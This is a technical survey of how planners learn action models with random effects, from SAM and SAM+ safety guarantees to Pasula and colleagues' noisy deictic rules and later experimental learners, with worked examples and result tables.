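# Learning Safe Action Models When Actions Have Random Effects

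## Actions with random effects and what a learner sees of them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program, called a planner, can choose actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. A planner needs an action model, which describes what each action requires and what it changes. People usually write action models by hand, which takes expertise and is error-prone, so researchers have looked for ways to learn them from recorded executions.

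Many actions do not turn out the same way every time, so a model of them has to give probabilities as well as effects. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, observe that small errors in these probabilities can accumulate over an execution until the planner's estimate of what will happen is badly wrong. A learner with limited recordings cannot avoid small errors and can at best bound them.

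### One action in PPDDL

*An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) uses a robot that fetches coffee on a rainy day, a simplified form of a problem that Dearden and Boutilier published in 1997. Five fluents, which are facts that are true or false in each state, describe the robot's world: whether the robot is in the office, whether it has an umbrella, whether it is wet, whether it has coffee, and whether the user has coffee. A state gives a value to all five, so there are 2⁵ = 32 states. A literal is a fluent or its negation (is-wet, ¬is-wet). We can treat a state as the set of literals that hold in it, so every state contains exactly one of is-wet and ¬is-wet.

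The usual notation for actions with random effects is PPDDL, the Probabilistic Planning Domain Description Language. Younes and Littman, in *PPDDL1.0*, defined it for the fourth International Planning Competition, the first to have a probabilistic track, by adding random effects and rewards to the older language PDDL. Here is the action of leaving the office without an umbrella, adapted from Juba and Stern's listing, which lacks one requirements flag and one closing parenthesis:

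```
(define (domain simplified-coffee)
  (:requirements :negative-preconditions :probabilistic-effects)
  (:predicates (in-office) (is-wet) (has-umbrella)
               (has-coffee) (user-has-coffee))
  (:action leave-office-without-umbrella
    :precondition (and (not (has-umbrella))
                       (in-office))
    :effect (and (probabilistic 0.9 (is-wet))
                 (not (in-office)))))
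```

The first line names the domain. The requirements line lists the language features a planner must support to read the file, which are probabilistic effects and preconditions that contain negations. The predicates are the five fluents. The action's name is followed by its precondition, the literals that must hold before the robot can take the action. Here, the robot must be in the office and have no umbrella. Under the semantics of Younes and Littman, applying an action where its precondition fails is an error.

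The effect has two parts. The robot ends up outside every time, because `(not (in-office))` stands alone with no probability in front of it. The `probabilistic` part makes is-wet true with probability 0.9. PPDDL lets the modeller leave out the remaining 0.1, which goes to an empty effect. Only the wetness is left alone in that case; the robot is still outside. Multiplying the two parts out gives the action's outcomes, the sets of changes that it may produce, with their probabilities:

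- ¬in-office and is-wet, with probability 0.9;
- ¬in-office alone, with probability 0.1.

Fluents that do not appear in an outcome keep their values. A robot that is already wet therefore stays wet under either outcome, so the action has only one possible result for that robot.

When effects are certain, a solution can be a fixed list of actions. When they are random the robot may stand in any of several states after the same action, so the solution is a policy: a rule that picks an action for every state that may arise. Success changes its meaning as well. Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1994), in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning*, gave up the demand that a plan provably achieve the goal and asked instead how probable it is that the plan achieves it. That quantity, for a policy, is its success probability. To compute it, take every sequence of states and actions that the policy can produce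 from the starting state, multiply the probabilities of the steps in each, and add up the products for the sequences that reach the goal:

success probability = Σ (over sequences that reach the goal) ∏ (over steps) Pr[s′ | s, π(s)]

where π(s) is the action that the policy picks in state s, and s′ is the next state. Suppose the goal is to be outside and dry, and the policy is to walk out without an umbrella and stop. There are two possible sequences of one step each, the dry one has probability 0.1, and so the success probability is 0.1. Trying again does not help, because no action in the domain dries the robot.

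### What a recording contains

A learner has trajectories instead of this listing. A trajectory is a recorded execution, a sequence that alternates between states and actions and begins and ends with a state. In one of Juba and Stern's trajectories, the robot leaves the office without an umbrella and stays dry, buys coffee, and gets wet on the way back, which makes three actions and four states. A learner usually cuts trajectories into transitions, each made up of an action and the states before and after it, and pools the transitions for each action.

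The learner may not try actions itself, so it learns from recordings of somebody else's executions, for example a human operator driving the robot. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) set up the problem in this form for cases where a failed execution has severe consequences or the agent cannot plan again after one. Its example is a team of nano-robots delivering a drug inside a patient.

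A transition shows one state in which the action's precondition held and one random draw from its effects, but it doesn't reveal the precondition or the probabilities. If a literal is present both before and after the action, the learner can't tell whether the action produced it again or left it alone. For example, a robot that is already wet when it goes outside and is still wet afterward provides no evidence about the 0.9 probability.

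### Three rules for reading a transition

The Safe Action Model learner, SAM for short, was first built for actions with certain effects. It rests on three rules, which Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, state for a single transition:

1. Not a precondition: a literal absent from the state before the action is not a precondition of the action.
2. Not an effect: a literal absent from the state after the action is not an effect of the action.
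3. Must be an effect: a literal absent before the action and present after it is an effect of the action.

All three follow from what preconditions and effects mean when nothing is random. If an action took place, its preconditions held before it and its effects are present afterwards. Only actions change anything, so whatever is new came from the action.

Leaving the office with an umbrella has deterministic effects, so we can use one observation of it to illustrate the rules. Before the action, the robot is in the office with an umbrella, dry, without coffee, and the user has no coffee. Afterwards, the only change is that the robot is outside. The "must be an effect" rule makes ¬in-office an effect. The "not an effect" rule excludes in-office, ¬has-umbrella, is-wet, has-coffee and user-has-coffee as effects. The "not a precondition" rule excludes the five literals that were false at the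 start. This leaves in-office, has-umbrella, ¬is-wet, ¬has-coffee and ¬user-has-coffee as possible preconditions, though only in-office and has-umbrella are actual preconditions.

SAM keeps all five. It starts with every literal as a precondition of every action and with no effects, then removes preconditions using the "not a precondition" rule and adds effects using the "must be an effect" rule. So after this one recording, the learned model does not allow the robot to leave with an umbrella if it already carries coffee. A second recording in which the robot does this would remove that restriction. SAM never applies the "not an effect" rule, because the list of effects starts empty, but the proof that the learned model can be trusted depends on that rule being true.

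The proof shows that SAM's learned model is safe. A learned model M is safe if, whenever M allows an action a in a state s, the real model also allows a in s and both models give the same next state. The first condition holds because SAM only removes literals that cannot be preconditions, so its preconditions always include the real ones. The second could fail only if SAM missed a real effect, since all the effects it learns are real. Suppose SAM missed an effect that is certain to occur. That literal was present after the action in every recording, but it never newly appeared, or SAM would have learned it as an effect. It was therefore also present before the action in every recording, so SAM keeps it as a precondition. The learned model then allows the action only where the literal already holds, and there the missed effect makes no difference.

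Applying the single-step result to each action in turn shows that every plan that is valid in the learned model is also valid in reality and passes through the states the model predicts. This holds for any number of trajectories, including zero, in which case the model contains no actions and is safe but useless.

More recordings give a more permissive model. Stern and Juba point out that no finite number of trajectories is certain to yield the exact real model, since some action may never occur in them, or may occur only in a narrow range of states. A planner that uses the learned model can therefore fail to find a plan where one exists. Juba and colleagues bound how often this happens. For a toy delivery domain with three actions, 324 trajectories are enough to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that the learned model fails on at most 5 per cent of problems like those in the recordings.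 In their experiments on twelve domains from planning competitions, where one action description covers, for example, every truck and every pair of places, SAM needed at most two trajectories to recover the real model. Chance affects only how many problems the model can solve, and any plan the planner finds is certain to be correct.

### Where the "not an effect" rule breaks

Three of Juba and Stern's trajectories begin with the robot leaving the office from the same state, dry and without the umbrella or coffee. It gets wet on the way out in only one of them. All three recordings are accurate, but the "must be an effect" rule applied to the wet exit implies that is-wet is an effect, while the "not an effect" rule applied to either dry exit implies that it is not.

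No model with deterministic effects fits both the wet exit and the dry exit. Aineto and Scala (2024) state in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* that, for deterministic actions, a set of effects agrees with a transition if and only if it contains every literal that newly appeared and no literal absent afterwards. Agreeing with the wet exit requires is-wet in the set, and agreeing with the dry exit rules it out, so no set agrees with both.

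A learner can detect a contradiction between recordings, although SAM would miss it because it never checks the "not an effect" rule, and would learn that the robot always gets wet. Recordings that agree with each other are more dangerous. Suppose the learner sees two exits without an umbrella and the robot stays dry both times, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. SAM then learns that the robot ends up outside and that nothing else changes. If the goal is to be outside and dry, a planner using this model finds a one-step plan that always succeeds according to the model but actually succeeds one time in ten.

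The proof of safety fails for random effects because it requires a missed effect to be present after the action in every recording, and a random effect may not be. For example, is-wet can be a real effect that never newly appeared and was never present before the action. It is then missing from both the learned preconditions and the learned effects.

No finite sample can support the exact safety that SAM has when effects are certain. Suppose the learner has n recordings of the robot leaving with an umbrella, all of them dry. In one possible world, the umbrella always works. In another, the robot gets wet with probability 0.001 on each exit. The second world produces n dry exits with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for a thousand recordings and above zero for every n. The recordings are the same in both worlds, so the learner must return the same model. A model that predicts a certain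 dry exit is wrong in the second world, and one that predicts a 0.001 chance of getting wet is wrong in the first. The only models that avoid both errors either forbid the action or allow any probability of getting wet, and neither kind is much use to a planner.

Part of the safety guarantee for deterministic actions still holds when effects are random. As Juba and Stern note, the "not a precondition" rule remains valid because an action can only have taken place where its preconditions were met. The robot can therefore always take any action that the learned model allows. The "must be an effect" rule also holds, since a literal that newly appeared belongs to at least one outcome, but the rule doesn't determine that outcome's probability. The learned model can no longer guarantee that nothing unexpected will happen. Instead, Juba and Stern's learner SAM+ gives a range for each probability,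 with a proof that the ranges contain the true values at a confidence level chosen beforehand. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, prove a counterpart for effects that occur together.

Random effects differ from noisy observation. The robot really gets wet on some exits and not on others, and the recording shows its condition correctly each time. If a sensor is faulty, the recorded state may be wrong, and then even the "not a precondition" rule fails, because a precondition that held may look absent.

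### What "safe" means here

In this literature, "safe" describes the relation between a learned model and the real one. A safe model does not mislead the planner. The term does not describe whether the states the robot reaches are good or bad, so a model that correctly predicts a 0.9 chance of the robot getting soaked can be safe even if water destroys the robot.

Elsewhere, "safe" usually describes the states themselves. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, contrast their definition with the one common in safe reinforcement learning, where some measure of the current state must never fall below a threshold. They still think the word is justified, in part because a model that is safe in their sense makes it possible to enforce the other kind of safety. For example, if the user requires that the robot stay dry, the planner looks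 for a plan that keeps it dry in the model, and that plan keeps it dry in reality too. Mordoch, Karat and colleagues made the same case in May 2026 in *Safe Learning of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations*. With random effects, the model gives only a probability that the plan will meet the requirement, and that probability is only as reliable as the learned probabilities it is based on.

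The two meanings are easy to confuse. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type, and write that a safe model would never permit the treatment for those patients. Under their own definition, however, a model that allows the medicine and correctly predicts the reaction is safe, and whoever states the planning problem has to rule the reaction out.

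## Experiments with noisy rules in simulated block worlds

In 2007, fifteen years before SAM+, Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling at MIT published a learner for actions with random effects in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, supporting it by experiments alone. In two worlds where they knew the true probabilities, they measured how far the learned probabilities were from them. In a third world, where nobody knew the true probabilities, they gave the learned model to a planner and measured how well the planner did.

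The third world is a physics simulation of a table, some cubes of different sizes and a robotic gripper. Piles are untidy and sometimes fall over, and the gripper is unreliable. The gripper has two actions. The action pickup(X) centres the gripper above block X, lowers it until it hits something, closes it and raises it. The action puton(X) centres the gripper above X, lowers it until it meets pressure, opens it and raises it. Because the gripper comes from above, pickup(X) usually grabs the top block of the stack when X is lower down.

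Both actions run in any state, so unlike with the coffee robot, there are no preconditions to learn. The learner has to find out which effects follow in which situations.

### The form of a rule

The facts in this world are relations between objects, mainly on(A, B), which is true when A presses down on B. Twenty blocks and a table give 21 × 21 = 441 fluents of this kind, so the rules use variables in place of particular blocks. Here is one of the rules that Pasula and colleagues give as an illustration, laid out for easier reading:

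```
action:      pickup(X)
references:  Y = the block under X      block(Y), on(X,Y)
context:     inhand-nil, height(Y) < 10
outcomes:    0.7   inhand(X), not on(X,Y), clear(Y)
             0.1   no change
             0.2   noise
```

The context lists the literals that must hold for the rule to apply. Here the gripper must be empty (inhand-nil) and Y must be less than ten blocks up. If the context doesn't hold, the robot may still attempt the action, but another rule covers the outcome. The rule for a block on the table gives a 0.8 probability of success. The rule for a gripper that already holds a block gives a 0.6 probability of dropping that block on the table.

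The variable Y is a deictic reference, which picks out an object by its relation to the action. In older notations, an action has to name every object it may change, so picking up a block becomes pickup(X, Y). The planner then has to consider every pair of blocks and reject nearly all of them. With a reference, the action names only X, and the rule finds Y. The rule applies only if exactly one object fits the reference. References can build on each other, for example "the block on top of the stack that contains X" and then "whatever is under that block".

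A toppling stack can end up in a huge number of arrangements, each of them very unlikely. Pasula and colleagues did not want to list them all or to call them impossible, so each rule has a noise outcome, which has a probability but no list of changes. The price is that a rule no longer gives a full distribution over next states. To score a rule against data, the learner still needs a number for every transition, and it gets one by pretending that noise leads to each possible state with the same tiny probability p_min:

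P̂(s′ | s, a) = p_min · P(noise) + Σ P(outcome i), summed over the outcomes i that turn s into s′

Pasula and colleagues set p_min to 10⁻⁷ in their experiments, so the rule above gives a toppled stack a probability of 0.2 × 10⁻⁷. P̂ is a lower bound on the rule's probability as long as p_min is no larger than the real chance of each state under noise. They concede that p_min can be larger than that, since some states, such as blocks floating in midair, cannot occur. They require only that p_min times the number of states be at most 1.

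A default rule covers every situation that no other rule covers. Its context is empty, and its two outcomes are "no change" and noise. The learner also uses the default rule when two other rules apply at once, which can happen outside the training examples because the learner prevents overlaps only on those examples.

### The score and the three searches

The learner looks for the rule set R with the highest score:

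S(R) = Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a) − α Σ PEN(r)

The first sum runs over all training transitions and measures how well the rules predict them. The second runs over the rules, and PEN(r) is the number of literals in rule r. The constant α, 0.5 in the experiments, is the penalty per literal. Pasula and colleagues use base-ten logarithms in their worked example, so a change that the rules attribute to noise with probability 1 lowers the score by 7 points, and each literal lowers it by half a point. A rule that predicts one such change with certainty can therefore contain up to 14 literals without lowering the score.

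This penalty leads the learner to do the opposite of SAM, which kept ¬has-coffee as a precondition for the coffee robot. In a noisy rule, the same literal lowers the score by half a point. If the robot never carries coffee in the recordings, the literal also improves no prediction, so the search drops it and the rule then also covers robots that carry coffee.

Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Pasula and colleagues use three nested searches.

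The innermost search fits the probabilities for a rule whose context and outcomes are already fixed. If each training example matches exactly one outcome, the best probability for an outcome is its share of the examples. But outcomes can overlap. For example, painting a block that is already painted and wet looks the same whether the painting worked or failed, and the noise outcome overlaps with every other outcome. In these cases, the search adjusts the probabilities step by step to make the data as likely as possible. The function it maximizes is concave, so it cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum, though different sets of probabilities may be equally good.

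The middle search chooses the outcomes. For example, suppose an action turns two coins both to heads or both to tails, with equal chances, and there are four recordings of it: tails-heads becomes heads-heads, heads-tails becomes heads-heads, heads-heads becomes tails-tails, and heads-heads stays as it is. The search starts with the smallest change in each recording, which gives four outcomes: first coin to heads, second coin to heads, both to tails, and no change. Then it merges the first two into "both to heads". The merged outcome explains all three recordings that end in two heads, so the search can drop the two single-coin outcomes and "no change", which leaves the action's two true outcomes.

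*Learning Probabilistic Relational Planning Rules* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2004) tested an earlier version of the learner, which had no noise outcome and no references, on 300 examples of coin flips. For the coupled flip just described, it found exactly two outcomes with any number of coins from two to six. When each coin flips independently, n coins need 2ⁿ outcomes. The search ended with an average of 5.5 outcomes for two coins, 11.25 for three and 20 for four, instead of 4, 8 and 16, and with five or six coins it did not finish in a reasonable time. For SAM+, Juba and Stern assume that, given the state and the action, each literal changes or stays independently of the others. Independent coins then need only two probabilities each, but no choice of those probabilities reproduces the coupled flip.

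The outermost search builds the rule set. It starts with only the default rule, so every change in the data counts as noise, and then repeatedly makes the single edit that raises the score most. Eleven operators generate the candidate edits. The most elaborate one takes an example covered by the default rule and writes the most specific rule possible for it, including every literal that is true of the objects involved and a reference for each changed object that the action does not name. It then drops literals as long as doing so raises the score. The other operators delete a rule, or alter one by adding or dropping a literal, a reference or a numerical limit. The search stops when no candidate edit raises the score.

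### A run on three examples

Pasula and colleagues trace the search on three transitions. In each, the gripper holds block B2 and attempts puton(B1). In the first two, block B0 is already on B1, and B2 lands on B0 in one and falls to the table in the other. In the third, B1 is clear and B2 lands on it.

With only the default rule, each transition is noise with probability 1 and contributes log 10⁻⁷ = −7, for a total of −21. The elaborate operator then proposes one rule for each transition:

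- From the landing on B0: "the held block lands on the block above X", 0.5, and noise, 0.5. The rule has no reference to the table, so the fall counts as noise.
- From the fall: "the held block lands on the table", "the held block lands on X" and noise, one third each. The rule covers all three transitions, but it has no reference to B0.
- From the clear block: "if X is clear, the held block lands on X", with probability 1.

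The table gives the score of each rule set that the search evaluates. Each rule set also contains the default rule, which has no literals.

| Rule set | Literals | Sum of logs | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule only | 0 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| Rule from the landing on B0 | 3 | −14.602 | 1.5 | −16.10 |
| Rule from the clear block | 3 | −14 | 1.5 | −15.5 |
| Rule from the fall | 4 | −8.443 | 2 | −10.443 |
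| Rule from the fall, with a reference to the block above X | 5 | −7.602 | 2.5 | −10.102 |
| The same, plus the rule from the clear block | 8 | −0.602 | 4 | −4.602 |

The search first picks the rule built from the fall, which scores −10.443. (Pasula and colleagues round the thirds to 0.33 here; exact thirds give −10.431.) This leaves no transitions for the default rule, so the search can only continue by altering the rule it picked. Adding a reference to the block above X removes the noise outcome, since the rule can now describe both the landing on B0 and the fall, with probability 0.5 each. But the altered rule no longer applies where X is clear, because no block is above X. The third transition therefore goes back to the default rule as noise, and the score improves only slightly, to −10.102.

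The learner can now add the rule for a clear block without removing any other rule, which raises the score to −4.602. Adding it earlier would have removed the rule from the fall, because that rule still covered the third transition and the learner removes any rule that shares an example with a new one. No further change raises the score, so the search ends with one rule for putting a block on a clear block and one for putting it on a block that has another on top.

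### Tests against known probabilities

For the first experiments, Pasula and colleagues wrote the true rules and sampled the training data from them. The slippery gripper domain, adapted from Draper, Hanks and Weld (1994), has blocks, a gripper and a nozzle that paints blocks. Painting succeeds with probability 0.7 and wets the gripper with probability 0.1. The gripper lifts a block off another block with probability 0.7 when dry and 0.33 when wet. Drying the gripper succeeds with probability 0.9.

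The trucks and drivers domain comes from a 2002 planning competition. Loading, driving and boarding each work with probability 0.9 and otherwise change nothing. Walking is harder to model because one time in ten the driver ends up at a random place connected by a path from the starting point.

They compared three versions of the learner. The propositional version writes rules about particular objects. The relational version can put variables in place of the objects that the action names, but it refers to any other object by its own name. The deictic version uses only variables and references. Each version learned four actions (paint, pickup, drive and walk) from training sets of 100 up to about 1,000 examples. In roughly half of the examples, the action had a chance of changing something. They averaged the results over ten trials, with 400 test examples, and measured the error as

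(1/|E|) Σ |P(E) − P̂(E)|

where the sum runs over the test transitions, P(E) is the probability of transition E under the real rules and P̂(E) is its probability under the learned ones. They call this the variational distance.

The relational version consistently had a smaller error than the propositional one. The deictic version did better still on paint, pickup and drive. On walk it quickly found the best rule it could express, but its language can't express "a random place with a path from here", so with more data the other two versions overtook it by listing particular places. Variables let the learner learn more from each example, because what it sees happen to one block informs its predictions for all blocks. In the 2004 experiments of Pasula and colleagues, rules learned from 100 or 200 examples in a four-block world did about as well in worlds with up to twenty blocks.

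These tests favor the learner. Apart from walking, the real actions have exactly the form that the learner searches through. The 2004 paper acknowledges this, saying there would be "a serious problem" if planning rules could not beat more general methods there. The error is also an average over test cases. If a rule is wrong by 0.9 in a situation that occurs in one test case in a hundred, this adds only 0.009 to the average, even if the gripper breaks something in that situation.

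### Tests in the physics simulator

The simulator has no written rules to compare with, so Pasula and colleagues judged a learned model by how well a planner did with it. The planner grows a tree of possible futures. For each action, it samples four next states from the learned rules, then repeats this from each of those states to a depth of four. It averages the values over the samples and takes the action with the highest value. The reward was the average height of the blocks, so the planner had to build tall stacks.

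Zettlemoyer, Pasula and Kaelbling (2005) describe the set-up in more detail in *Learning Planning Rules in Noisy Stochastic Worlds*. The world held twenty blocks in five sizes and five colours. Size affects how stable a stack is, and the gripper cannot grasp giant blocks. Colour has no effect, and they included it to distract the learner. The training data came from random actions in random starting states, and the planner then acted for ten steps.

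Doing nothing earned an average total of 9.2. A human expert who directed the gripper earned 16.2, short of the theoretical maximum because actions sometimes went wrong. The full learner earned nearly as much as the human. The comparison was informal, and the human had the advantage of seeing the whole scene, while the planner had only the blocks' sizes and the relations between them. Each point on the learning curves is the average of 15 planning trials, five for each of three rule sets learned from different training data.

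The full learner also built its own concepts. It started with "on", the types and sizes of the objects, and a few ways of combining facts. It then ran the rule search repeatedly, keeping any new concepts that appeared in the rules. From "on" it could build "above", by following a chain of blocks, and from "above" and "clear" it could build "the top block of the stack that contains X". An additional penalty for each concept used kept it from creating concepts that fit single examples. It rediscovered all six concepts that Pasula and colleagues had written by hand for a comparison version, and it did slightly better than that version on small training sets.

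They then took parts away to see which of them mattered:

- Without noise outcomes, but with all the hand-written concepts, the rules had to explain every effect in the data. They fitted accidents of the training examples, and the planner earned about as much as by doing nothing.
- With noise outcomes but only the traditional vocabulary of block worlds, which has no word for "above", for height or for the top of a stack, the reward was again about that of doing nothing.
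- Without references, the learner produced a few very noisy rules, and the planner did not try to act at all.

In the first two cases the planner acted, but badly. The learner without noise outcomes also took hours, while the full learner took minutes.

Some of the learned rules capture physical detail that a person might not think to write down. In one, the empty gripper tries to pick up a small block that sits on top of another block. It lifts both with probability 0.8, lifts only the small one with probability 0.1, and lifts the small one while the other falls to the table with probability 0.1. In another, the gripper puts a held block onto a stack with a small block on top. The held block lands on the small one with probability 0.62 and on the table with probability 0.12. Both blocks end up on the table with probability 0.04, and the remaining 0.22 is noise.

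The 2005 and 2007 papers give the same two baselines and describe the curves in nearly the same words, but they list different settings. The 2005 paper uses α = 1.0, p_min = 0.00001, a tree depth of three and five samples per action. The 2007 paper uses α = 0.5, p_min = 0.0000001, a tree depth of four and four samples per action. The baselines do not depend on these settings, so the curves may still come from separate runs. Neither paper compares settings, but the choice can make a difference, as the three puton examples below show.

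### Where a guarantee is missing

Juba and Stern correctly write that this learner and similar ones come without theoretical guarantees. They also list it among methods that learn from incomplete observations, but in the 2007 article Pasula and colleagues assume that the learner sees every state completely and correctly, an assumption they call "ultimately indefensible". Their learner therefore works from the same kind of recordings as SAM+, and it lacks a guarantee because of how it uses them.

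In the three-example run, the rule for putting a block on a clear block has a probability of 1, based on one recording. If the held block landed correctly only half the time, the learner would still have a 50% chance of returning the same rule from one recording. The 0.5 in the other rule is based on two recordings. Both numbers are point estimates, and the rules don't show that they are less reliable than estimates from a thousand recordings. SAM+ shows this difference by giving ranges that narrow as recordings accumulate.

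The bound P̂ does not fill this gap. It is a lower bound on the probability that the fitted rule assigns to a transition, and it can be higher or lower than the transition's true probability.

A greedy search can also stop too early. Pasula and colleagues write that it usually reaches only a local optimum, where no single change improves the rules although a better set exists. This happens in their own example when it is rerun with the 2005 settings, α = 1.0 and p_min = 0.00001, still using base-ten logarithms. The rule from the fall still scores best in the first round, at −10.431 with exact thirds. But the reference to the block above X now carries a penalty of a full point and improves the predictions by only 0.83, so adding it lowers the score to −10.602. No other operator finds an improvement, so the search stops with a rule that treats one landing in three as noise. The two-rule set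 that the original run ended with would have scored −8.602.

Unlike SAM's model, the noisy-rule model lets the planner choose any action in any state and always gives a prediction, even in situations that differ from all the training data. After the three-example run, the default rule covers no examples, so the learner has no evidence for it, but still leaves it at "no change" with probability 1.

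A learned rule can also be wrong when applied to new cases. Suppose a fourth block is added and B1 has two blocks stacked on it. The rule for an occupied block still applies, with its reference now pointing to the middle block, and it gives a 0.5 chance that the held block lands on the middle block, even though another block is already there. Pasula and colleagues note that the learner would need examples with higher stacks to find the more general rule. Two learned rules may also both fit a new state, in which case the default rule applies. Pasula and colleagues expect this to be rare with enough training data but do not bound how often it happens.

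The planner also needs a value for the state after noise, but it has no description of that state. Pasula and colleagues use the value of staying in the present state multiplied by 0.75, which they call "only a guess". In the rule for a stack with a small block on top, the guess applies to 22 per cent of attempts, and it is the same whether the noise is a harmless slip or the collapse of the whole stack. The researchers note that a collapse should count for much more when the goal is a tall stack than when the goal is to have all the blocks on the table.

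A planner could instead treat every noise outcome as a failure. This would give a lower bound on a policy's success probability if the other probabilities were right, but those are point estimates, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

Pasula and colleagues accepted these limits because they wanted a compact model that predicts well enough to plan with, in worlds where a complete model is out of reach. A richer rule language gives the learner more ways to fit accidents in the data, and events too unlikely to matter for planning can go unmodelled. Their simulator results support leaving such events out, since the version without noise outcomes had to explain everything and did no better than doing nothing. The argument holds as long as the rare events are also unimportant. If a rare event is one to avoid, such as a falling stack that damages the gripper, the learner is likely to put it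 in the noise outcome, where the planner cannot tell it from a harmless slip.

In 2007, a planner using rules learned from a few hundred random actions came close to a human operator in a noisy physical simulation. This was a real advance, and noisy deictic rules stayed in use. *GLIB* (2020), a method for choosing which actions to try while learning a model, represents its models as these rules and passes them to planners that read PPDDL. PPDDL has no noise outcome, so a translation has to replace the noise outcome with some definite effect. Juba and Stern believe that SAM+ could incorporate deictic references. The guarantee Deng and Juba proved in 2026 covers actions with a few outcomes that each change many facts at once, as the outcomes of noisy deictic rules do.

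## Experiments with later learners of probabilistic actions

Several learners published after 2007 kept the noisy-rule learner's score, which weighs fit against length, and its method of fitting probabilities to recorded outcomes. They differ from it mainly in the data they learn from. Some handle events that no action causes, some gather their own data while solving problems, and since 2025 some have used language models to propose the rules. None of them has a guarantee, so the evidence for each is experimental.

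### Events that no action causes

PPDDL attaches every effect to an action, so it cannot directly describe an event that happens whether or not the robot moves, such as a traffic light changing. *Relational Reinforcement Learning for Planning with Exogenous Effects* (Martínez, Alenyà and colleagues, 2017) presents a learner that covers such events too. Each of its rules predicts a single literal. For example, one rule predicts that a robot that tries to move to an adjacent position will be there in the next state with probability 0.82. A rule may also leave out the action, and then it applies at every step, whatever the robot does.

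The learner takes complete, correct transitions as input, like the 2007 learner. It generates candidate rules and sets each rule's probability by counting. Among the transitions where the rule's conditions hold, the probability is the share after which the predicted literal is present. A search then picks the set of rules with the highest score:

score = average log-likelihood of the transitions − α Σ (literals in the rule) / (1 − e^(−2ε²n))

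The sum runs over the rules, n is the number of transitions that a rule covers, and ε is the error that the researchers tolerate in a probability, 0.2 in most of their tests. The divisor comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a share observed in n independent trials is likely to be from the true probability. With 10 transitions the divisor is 0.55, which almost doubles the penalty for each literal. With 50 it is 0.98, which barely changes the penalty.

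SAM+ uses a form of the same inequality, but it passes the resulting range to the planner. Martínez and colleagues use the inequality only to choose rules, and the planner receives a single number for each. The 0.55 is also not a valid confidence level. For errors in both directions, Hoeffding's inequality has a factor of 2 in front of the exponential, which lowers the value for 10 transitions from 0.55 to 0.10. The inequality also assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the data, whereas this search picks rules because they fit the data. The term still made the learned models more accurate when there were few transitions.

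Martínez and colleagues tested the learner on three domains from the 2014 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, with up to 150 or 200 random transitions and 50 runs per setting. They measured average error by variational distance, as Pasula and colleagues had. In Triangle Tireworld, where a car may get a flat tyre and there are no outside events, the new learner did about as well as the 2007 one. In Crossing Traffic and Elevators, which have outside events, the 2007 learner did worse. Its search changes one rule at a time, but a transition that contains both an action's effect and an outside event may need two new rules, and adding either one alone lowers the score. The search therefore produced complicated rules for combinations of the two.

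Each rule predicts one literal, so the new learner cannot represent effects that occur together, and Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot learn the slippery gripper domain. It is also slow on large domains. Generating the candidate rules from 100 Elevators transitions took up to two hours.

They also relate average error to success in planning. As an intuition, they suggest that a planner finds a plan that can solve the task more than nine times in ten when the variational distance is below 0.09 in Triangle Tireworld, 0.15 in Crossing Traffic or 0.1 in Elevators. An average error that is low enough in one domain can therefore be too high in another, and even below the threshold up to one task in ten may fail.

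In a robot trial, an arm cleared tableware from a table while new pieces kept arriving and waiter robots carried piles to the kitchen. Learning these outside events let the arm clear the table more efficiently. The system can also ask a human teacher for a demonstration when its model yields no plan with a high enough value. In *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations*, Martínez, Alenyà and Torras use such requests to reduce the number of actions a robot has to try.

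Other robot tasks have results that no short list of outcomes can describe, such as where an object ends up after a push. Xia, Wang and Kaelbling, in *Learning structured transition models for multi-object manipulation*, kept the references of the 2007 rules and replaced the list of outcomes with neural networks that predict a mean and a variance for each property of the affected objects. In simulated pushing of stacked objects, these rules needed less data than a baseline that took in the whole scene. Nitti, Ravkic and colleagues learned probabilistic programs that predict the effects of a robot arm's actions, and then planned with them. A predicted variance describes the spread of results in the data but not how far the network's estimate may be off when there are few examples.

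### Learning while solving problems

Ng and Petrick's 2019 paper *Incremental Learning of Planning Actions in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* puts the 2007 rule search inside an agent, ILM, that gathers its own data. ILM attempts ten problems in a row, carrying its model from one to the next but discarding the recordings, since the probabilities may shift over time in some applications.

The agent estimates probabilities by maximum likelihood from the successful executions in the current problem. Because there are so few of these executions, Ng and Petrick added two safeguards. A penalty keeps the new rules close to the old ones, and the agent rejects the new rules if an outcome in the old model never occurs in the new data. Neither safeguard helps with an outcome the agent has never observed. In their version of Tireworld, each move has a 0.25 chance of causing a flat tyre. After five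 moves, there is a 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, probability that the agent has seen no flat tyre and so has no reason yet to include one in its model.

ILM also learns from attempts that fail because a precondition does not hold. If an action failed in an earlier state, and every literal about its objects that holds now also held then, the action must fail again because the missing precondition is still missing. Like SAM's "not a precondition" rule, this inference stays certain when effects are random, but it needs records of failed attempts. It saves a lot of effort in the Logistics domain, where even the smallest problems have 432 ways to fill in the arguments for driving a truck and only two of them can succeed.

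Ng and Petrick ran 50 independent trials of the ten problems in each of three domains. The table gives the number of trials that reached the goal, averaged over the problems in each row. Each cell lists ILM's result first and R-MAX's second. R-MAX is an older exploring learner that has a proof of efficiency and keeps all its past data.

| Problems | Tireworld | Exploding Blocksworld | Logistics |
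|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (small) | 18 / 6 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| 2–3 (small) | 38 / 16 | 22 / 10 | 10 / 3 |
| 4–6 (medium) | 17 / 13 | 27 / 8 | 20 / 6 |
| 7–10 (large) | 6 / 2 | 17 / 9 | 18 / 17 |

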